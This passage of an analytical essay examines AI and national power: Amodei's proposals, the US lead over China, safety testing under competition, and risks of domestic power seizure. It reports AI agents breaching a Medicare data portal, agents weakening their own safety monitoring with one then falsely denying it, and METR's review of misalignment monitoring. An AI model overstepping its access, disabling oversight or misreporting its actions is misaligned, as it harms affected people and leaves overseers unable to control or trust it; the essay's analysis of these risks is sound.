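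Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. His proposal would limit that power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It would also guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Export controls designed to keep technology from foreigners do not include such limits.

China's government may find it easier to direct AI towards military work than the US government would, as Amodei suggested in 2025. If so, part of the American lead in models would be worth less than it looks, because the American armed forces would get only the AI they could buy on agreed terms. Either government could still find that the AI doesn't do what its operators want.

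### AI workers that do not follow instructions

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

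On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might have pursued their tasks too persistently, but it had no satisfying explanation.

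These cases do not show how often agents misbehave. OpenAI can publish only the cases it notices. Its agents also carry out an enormous number of tasks, so the rate could be very low. But even a low rate would matter in a workforce this large. If ten million AI workers each completed ten tasks a day and one task in a million went seriously wrong, there would be 100 serious failures a day.

Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way, because they share whatever flaws its training left. A situation that confuses one copy may confuse all of them. An army of a million people includes some who are careless or disloyal, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once. If millions of copies worked as intelligence analysts and all misread the same report, their agreement would look like strong evidence that they were right.

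People could check the work, but this would shrink the useful workforce. If one person could properly review the output of 20 AI workers, ten million AI workers would need 500,000 reviewers, equal to more than a third of active-duty American troops. Other AI could do most of the reviewing if the owner trusted it. A country with older AI that it understood well might be able to give its AI workers more freedom and so get more from each.

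The problem should be mild in work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much of software. It is worst where the owner learns of a mistake too late, as with military strategy or a weapon that chooses its own targets. In explaining one of its two limits, Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

A more serious possibility is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. METR, which also ran the timed software tests, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards or training. It called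 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed, based on some examples that the public version left out.

That is poor support for Amodei's argument, which is about AI much more capable than the models METR considered. The main reason for thinking the 2026 models safe would no longer apply to a country of geniuses. Better safeguards might provide another reason, but someone would have to develop and test them before handing weapons research over to the AI.

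### Whether a longer lead makes AI safer

Competition could shorten that testing. Mateusz argues that a race for a decisive advantage encourages both sides to cut corners on safety, and quotes a critic who calls it a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes. The leader has a particular reason to hurry if it believes being three years behind means losing everything.

The usual reply is that a longer lead reduces the pressure. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States would need a healthy lead to have any margin for getting safety right. A developer can spend six months studying strange behaviour in its newest model without losing first place only if it is more than six months ahead. On this view, chip controls also help safety because they lengthen the lead.

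The reply is sound but incomplete, because a lead can run out quickly if every generation of AI needs extra safety testing. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, both sides could produce a new generation every four months, and the leader adds two months of testing to each one while the follower adds none. The lead falls to one month after three generations and disappears during the fourth. A two-year lead would last 12 generations.

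The leader does not pull ahead during those months of safety work. Amodei wants a lead to provide both military superiority and time for caution. It can provide some of each, but a country that used all of a three-year lead for testing would have no lead when it finished. A country that expected its lead to grow by itself would be especially reluctant to stop, since each month of delay would lose it more than a month's progress.

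There is little evidence about how leaders in AI use the time their lead gives them. In April, Anthropic gave up some of its lead for safety by restricting access to Mythos Preview. Two months later it released Fable 5, and within three days officials had lost confidence in its safeguards.

Leading companies also cannot use most of the national lead to pause, because their closest competitors are American. If Anthropic had paused for two months after Mythos Preview, the United States would still have been ahead of China, but Anthropic might have been behind OpenAI. A rule for all American companies would remove much of this problem. Amodei's proposal to require testing by outside experts would be such a rule for models above a set amount of computing power, though it would reduce the lead over China. Without such a rule, a longer national lead may mostly give American companies more time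 to race each other.

### Who would hold the power at home

If a government overcame all these difficulties and had a vast AI workforce that did exactly as it was told, its own citizens might have the most to fear. Amodei warned in June that powerful AI could enable a "surprise seizure of power" by a government or a company.

Amodei reasons that rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but members of the elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Amodei thinks a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would reject. AI surveillance could also find likely opponents early.

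Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for these two purposes, autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its limits made Claude less useful to the state but were also a check on the state's power. The appeals court majority worried that a model might stop working during an operation. Amodei worries more about autonomous weapons that never stop, and he wants them to be subject to courts and legislation as well as commanders, perhaps with a judge or legal panel holding an off switch. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's.

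Such checks would have military drawbacks. An enemy would try to trigger the off switch, and a commander might hesitate to rely on drones that a court could disable. A rival without these checks could use its AI workforce more freely, although its leaders would have to worry about who else might gain control of it. The checks seem worth these drawbacks for weapons used at home, where few genuine emergencies would require an army that cannot refuse orders.

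Leaving the AI workforce with companies would not solve the problem. Amodei cites the British East India Company, which had a private army of about 200,000 soldiers by the early 1800s and governed much of India. He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely be given full control of AI, and that AI companies need more internal checks than ordinary firms. Anthropic has a trust meant to hold it to its mission, but outsiders have little evidence of how such a body would act if billions of dollars or a war were at stake.

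Mateusz likewise argues that the race itself might erode the democracy it was supposed to protect, if a small group of officials and AI developers gained power over the rest of the world. This could happen without a coup, because a government that could collect taxes from a few AI companies, fight with drones and run its offices with AI would depend much less on the cooperation of its workers and soldiers, who would lose much of their ability to bargain with it.

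Ordinary citizens might not get much of the money either. Amodei fears very fast growth with very high inequality, because AI could replace a large share of human work. He suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for employers to keep staff and, if job losses prove permanent, a basic income funded by taxes on the companies that profit or by higher capital gains taxes. Voters would have to win these measures while governments and companies still needed their support.
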